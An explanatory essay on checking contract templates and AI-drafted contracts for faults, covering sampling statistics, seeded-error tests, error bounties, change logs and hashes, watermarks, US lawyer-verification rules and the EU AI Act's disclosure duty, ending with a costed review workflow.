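One careful review of a template protects every contract made from it, which can justify many hours of work. The most useful method is to work through possible events, because reading the words in order rarely reveals what is missing. The lawyer asks what would happen under the contract if the supplier went bankrupt, a hacker stole the customer's data, or a price index used in the contract ceased to exist. This can reveal contradictions and missing exceptions, as well as unenforceable terms if the reader knows the law.

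At least one reviewer should have experience handling disputes. The company should also tell reviewers to report faults that favour it, because courts often strike out such terms. In the sovereign bond market, governments' lawyers had no reason to report faults that favoured their clients.

Two lawyers who read the template separately can also estimate how many faults remain. If one finds n₁ faults, the other finds n₂, and m faults are on both lists, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ ÷ m. For example, if they find 12 and 10, with 8 in common, the estimated total is 15. They have found 14 different faults between them, so about one is left. The estimate is usually too low for contracts, because both lawyers tend to miss the same difficult faults.

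Reading the template won't catch faults that enter later, such as a wrong date in a blank or a clause the other side alters.

### What a clean sample of 300 shows

A company can also read some finished contracts at random. This catches few faults directly, but it limits how common they can be. If a share p of all documents is faulty, the chance that 300 random documents are all sound is

(1 − p)^300

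If 1% of a company's documents were faulty, a random sample of 300 would show no fault about 5% of the time. So if 300 documents show no fault, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the sample size is a quick way to get the same answer. The true rate may be much lower, but up to about 100 faulty contracts could remain among 10,000.

The calculation assumes that readers find every fault in the contracts they read. If they find only 70%, the chance of a clean result becomes (1 − 0.7p)^300, and the bound rises to about 1.4%, or 140 contracts. Readers may find a far smaller share of missing exceptions. If they found 25%, the share of omissions that one AI judge detected in medical notes, the bound would be 4%. A company should therefore calculate a separate bound for each kind of fault.

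The bound also applies only to the collection as a whole. If 200 of the 10,000 contracts are with government bodies, the sample will include about six of them, and six clean contracts rule out only fault rates above about 39%. Reading 300 copies of one template doesn't test its wording 300 separate times, because a reader who overlooks a missing exception in the first copy is unlikely to notice it in the others.

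Random sampling is unlikely to catch a clause that someone planted in a single contract. If a company samples 3% of its contracts and its reader notices 70% of planted clauses, it has about a 2% chance of finding the clause. For an even chance, it would have to read more than 7,000 contracts. It would do better to choose contracts by risk, such as the largest ones and those changed shortly before signing.

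### Testing the reviewers

The 70% in that calculation needs a source, and lawyers' own impressions are unreliable. A company can measure its reviewers' recall and false-alarm rate with a seeded-error test, which mixes altered copies of its contracts and some sound ones into the ordinary review queue.

Small tests produce imprecise estimates. If a reviewer finds 14 of 20 planted faults, the measured recall is 70%, but the true figure could be from about 46% to 88%. Finding 70 of 100 narrows the range to about 60–79%. The result also applies only to the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant, and a planted fault may be easier to spot than a natural-sounding one that a model wrote.

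Regular tests with planted faults may also keep reviewers alert. People tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, as weapons are in luggage scans, and airport scanners insert images of fake weapons partly for this reason. In a law department, a planted fault could end up in a signed contract, so the altered copies should stay in a system that can't send anything out for signature.

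### Paying outsiders to find faults

Outsiders can look for faults that a company's own reviewers never imagined. *Bounties for Errors* (Rasmussen and Simkovic, 2020) opens with an example in which investors had bet that the home builder Hovnanian would default on its debts. In return for cheap finance from a hedge fund, Hovnanian agreed to skip an interest payment of just over $1 million that it owed to one of its own affiliates. It kept paying its other bondholders, staff and suppliers. The only purpose of the default was to make the bets pay out, and the wording of the contracts allowed it.

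Investors already pay specialist firms to analyse loan agreements, but usually after the text is final, when the aim is to exploit a gap or avoid it. Rasmussen and Simkovic want a trade association, regulator or similar body to pay people who report gaps early enough for someone to close them. Approved readers would see late drafts under a promise of confidentiality, or the organisation could first remove the parties' names. It would pay the first person to report each fault, and pay more for faults that could do more damage. It could also publish the value of contracts that share the same wording, so that readers concentrate on the most widespread text.

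The main difficulty is that a person who finds a gap can legally sell the information to a hedge fund, which may pay more than the association. Rasmussen and Simkovic reply that with enough readers, the fund would have to buy the silence of everyone who noticed the gap. They also raise two difficulties that are harder to dismiss. Someone has to decide whether a reported gap is plausible enough to deserve payment, although the scheme could pay a rejected claimant later if the problem materialised. Lenders who didn't contribute could copy the corrected wording for free. Late reports would still help by stopping lawyers from copying the fault into the next deal.

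The evidence for the proposal comes from software companies, which pay bounties for security flaws and often find them more cheaply this way than through their own staff. Both the evidence and the proposal predate language models. Rasmussen and Simkovic expected that sorting reports from unknown readers would be expensive at first, and it would probably cost more now that anyone can ask a chatbot for a list of supposed faults.

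Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade contracts on the outcome of future events, runs small bounty programs for faults in its contracts. Under its *Market Bug Bounty Program*, the first user to report a fault in a contract's rules can earn from $25 to more than $1,000. Kalshi's examples include a date placeholder that the software never filled in and a summary that contradicts the full rules. Its *Contract Draft Bug Bounty Program* offers $25 to $100 for faults in drafts. One example is a contract on the winner of a reality show that doesn't include an exception in case the channel cancels the show.

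Kalshi alone decides whether a report deserves payment, and a trader who finds a serious gap may earn more by trading on it, although trading before reporting forfeits the bounty. Its users also have money at stake in the wording, while most people who click "I agree" don't feel that they do. Still, one customer found Squaremouth's hidden $10,000 prize within about a day, so a large enough reward can attract a reader to ordinary consumer terms. Bounties suit public text such as online terms and industry forms, but are much less practical for a private supply contract or a will.

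### Records of origin and change

A clause-level change log records which template version each clause came from, who or what changed it and when, and who approved the change. The log doesn't detect faults, but it helps a company trace them. If a lawyer finds an exception missing from one contract, the company can use the log to find every other contract with a clause from the same source, even if a model varied the wording. The log can also help show whether a clause was altered deliberately or by mistake. A similar record might have settled where the false citations in Newfoundland's education report came from.

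A cryptographic hash, a short string that software calculates from a text, proves that the text has not changed. With SHA-256, a common method, the string has 64 characters, and changing "more" to "less" in the text produces a completely different one. A company can store the hash of each approved clause and recalculate it before signing. It should hash the clause's wording rather than the Word file, because saving a file can change its hash even when the words stay the same.

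Someone who can edit both the clause and the stored hash can defeat this check. A digital signature prevents that. The approving lawyer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this key signed this exact text. But if two parties sign a contract that has already been altered, as Hand and his employer did, their signatures cover the planted clause too.

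When a language model drafts a clause, the log should also record the model and its version, the prompt, the documents the tool retrieved and the model's full answer. The prompt alone isn't enough, because the same prompt can produce different wording the next day. These records might help either side in a dispute over a missing exception, but it is unclear whether a court would consider them. Common-law courts restrict the use of outside evidence to change or explain a written contract, and Wang notes that it is unsettled whether prompts count as part of the negotiations or whether the parties should attach them to the contract.

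Watermarks can show that a model probably wrote a passage when no log exists. In a common design, a secret key splits the model's vocabulary into two lists before each word, and the software nudges the model towards the first list. Readers see nothing unusual, but someone with the key can count the words that came from the first list. In an 80-word clause, a person would choose about 40 of them by chance, and would choose at least 56 only about one time in 4,000. If a model's clause contains 56 and an editor then replaces half the words, the expected count falls to 48, which ordinary human text would reach about one time in 20. In a 50-clause contract written entirely by people, two or three clauses would score that high.

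Boilerplate is hard to watermark because watermarking works by shifting a model's word choices, and in boilerplate the next word is often almost certain. A company that uses AI openly also gains almost nothing from learning that AI wrote a clause.

A complete log, a matching hash and a valid signature don't show that a clause is correct. A liability cap with no fraud exception can have all three if the lawyer who signed it missed the omission.

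### What lawyers must check

Lawyers are responsible for faulty drafts, whether a person or an AI wrote them. The American Bar Association applied this principle to AI in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. In one example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts need not read them all if they have tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate.

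Such a test can be weak, because a tool that makes no mistakes on 50 contracts could still have a true error rate of almost 6%. An article in National Law Review criticises the opinion for letting past experience with a tool justify less checking, because developers keep changing the tools. The opinion itself describes AI as a rapidly moving target. It is also not binding, as Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* points out, and the binding duties come from the states.

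| Rule or guidance | Status in December 2026 | Does it reach contracts and wills? |
|---|---|---|
| American Bar Association, Formal Opinion 512 | Advice since July 2024 | Yes |
| Colorado conduct rules, new comments on AI | In force since 8 January 2026 | Yes, as part of all legal services |
| New York courts, Part 161 | In force since 1 June 2026 | No, only court papers |
| New York State Bar Association guidelines | Approved 31 October 2026, advisory | Yes, as AI-assisted work |
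| California, Senate Bill 574 | Signed, in force from 1 January 2027 | Yes, though the strictest duty concerns court citations |
| California conduct rules, AI amendments | Proposed, second comment period closed 6 August 2026 | Yes, but explicit verification covers only cited authorities |

Under the comments in the Colorado Judicial Branch's *Rule Change 2026(02)* (2026), relying on technology does not diminish a lawyer's duty to exercise independent judgment. According to LexBlog's *NY New Rules Artificial Intelligence and the Law* (2026), New York's courts don't require lawyers to disclose that they used AI, but do require them to independently verify that a filing contains no invented cases or other false information. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) include a guideline on diligence and verification.

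LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) describes California's first proposal, which would have created a much broader duty. Lawyers would have had to "independently review, verify and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" used for a client, according to the wording quoted in Daily Journal's *California State Bar's proposed AI ethics rules put attorneys on notice* (2026). A committee rewrote the proposal after public comments. The version in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls for professional judgment about inputs and outputs, but explicitly calls for verification only of the authorities a lawyer cites.

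Senate Bill 574 partly restores the broader duty. From January, California lawyers must take "reasonable steps" to verify all material they produce with AI, according to California Courts Newsroom's *California lawmakers pass bill governing lawyers' use of AI* (2026). They must also personally verify every citation in a court filing. Carolino (2026), in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use*, quotes the law firm Holland & Knight, which says reasonable verification may involve confirming that a cited authority exists, is still good law and supports the point. That advice helps little with a contract, where the fault is often a missing sentence. The State Bar of California's *Generative AI Practical Guidance* sensibly adds that AI agents with greater autonomy need more supervision and verification.

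### The European disclosure duty

Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act instead requires an organisation that uses AI to generate or alter text to disclose this if it publishes the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*. The law firm Peterka Partners notes that the duty depends on the date of publication, so an organisation that drafted a text with AI in 2025 and publishes it now must label it unless an exception applies.

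Most boilerplate falls outside the duty. The European Commission's July guidelines (2026) exclude text that only a closed group can see, such as private professional correspondence and documents on a company's internal network. This exclusion covers supply contracts, wills and expenses policies. Online terms are public, but they mostly set rules for customers and don't contribute to a public debate, so they are probably excluded too. Privacy policies are a closer case, because the Commission counts the protection of fundamental rights as a matter of public interest. The duty clearly covers government policies and listed companies' reports to investors.

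An organisation can leave out the label if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. On the Commission's reading, someone with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance and at least check the facts. Spell-checking, cursory approval and automated review, including review by a second AI model, don't count. The exception also no longer applies if anyone uses AI to make a substantive change after sign-off.

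Enforcement is the weak point, because an unlabelled text looks the same whether or not somebody reviewed it properly. A regulator would have to ask how the review worked. A change log naming the reviewer, together with a hash of the text taken at sign-off, would be good evidence that a real review took place. The guidelines are also only the Commission's interpretation, and a court could accept a lighter review. Even a conscientious review can leave a fault in place. Checking facts should expose an invented citation, but it could miss an omitted exception because the omission is not a false statement.

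The Commission doesn't accept a disclosure that appears only in terms of use, because users often don't read them. An organisation also can't rely on the machine-readable marks that Article 50(2) requires makers of AI systems to put in their output, because readers can't see them. Foxxe Labs' *EU AI Act's Article 50 Transparency Guidelines* (2026) reports that a grace period for "transparency solutions", which appear to be these marks, ended on 2 December 2026.

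### A workflow for 10,000 contracts a year

A hypothetical company issues 10,000 customer contracts a year from five templates. In 8,000, a model fills in the blanks and nothing else changes. Customers negotiate the other 2,000, and the company's lawyers use a model to edit the text. The hours below are invented but realistic enough to compare the checks.

| Check | What people do | Hours a year |
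|---|---|---|
| Template reading | Two lawyers separately spend ten hours on each template | 100 |
| Blanks against the order record | Software checks every contract, and staff resolve 100 mismatches | 25 |
| Final text against approved text | Software checks every contract, and a lawyer spends 15 minutes on the changes in each negotiated one | 500 |
| Second model from another maker | It reads the negotiated contracts with the deal facts, and a lawyer checks 400 flags | 100 |
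| Random sample | Lawyers read 300 finished contracts in full | 300 |
| Seeded-error test | Reviewers check 100 altered copies in the normal queue | 25 |

The total is 1,050 hours, which costs $315,000 at $300 an hour, or about $32 per contract, plus the software. Spending an hour reading each contract would cost $3 million. Different checks apply to the four kinds of fault.

| Fault | How it gets in | Check that should catch it | How it could still escape |
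|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong term: 30 days to pay, though the parties agreed 60 | The model misreads an email when filling a blank | Blanks against the order record | The order record has the same mistake |
| Missing carve-out: a liability cap with no fraud exception | The template never had one | Template reading | Both lawyers overlook it |
| Unenforceable term: price rises without notice | Someone copied it from a competitor | Template reading, with a list of forbidden terms | The law changes after the reading |
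| Planted clause: "no more than" becomes "no less than" | The customer's lawyer alters the returned draft | Final text against approved text | The company's lawyer accepts the marked change without thinking |

The comparison software will always mark the planted clause, whereas the random sample has about a 2% chance of finding it. A lawyer must then notice the clause while reviewing thousands of marked changes a year, nearly all of them harmless. The software should therefore list changes to price, liability and termination first, and the seeded-error test should include altered words in those clauses.

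If neither template reader notices that the fraud exception is missing, the copies will share the fault, and neither the comparison nor a sample of copies is likely to reveal it. The second model might find it when reviewing a negotiated contract. The change log is then worth the effort of keeping, because it lists every contract with the same cap and the company can propose an amendment before a dispute arises.

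An exception needed for only one deal is the hardest to protect. For example, the salesperson may be the only person who knows that a payroll customer will hand over its employees' bank details, and nothing in the template or the approved text will prompt anyone to ask. The workflow should therefore start with a short form where the salesperson describes what the customer will hand over and what could go badly wrong. The drafting model, the second model and the lawyer should all receive the answers.
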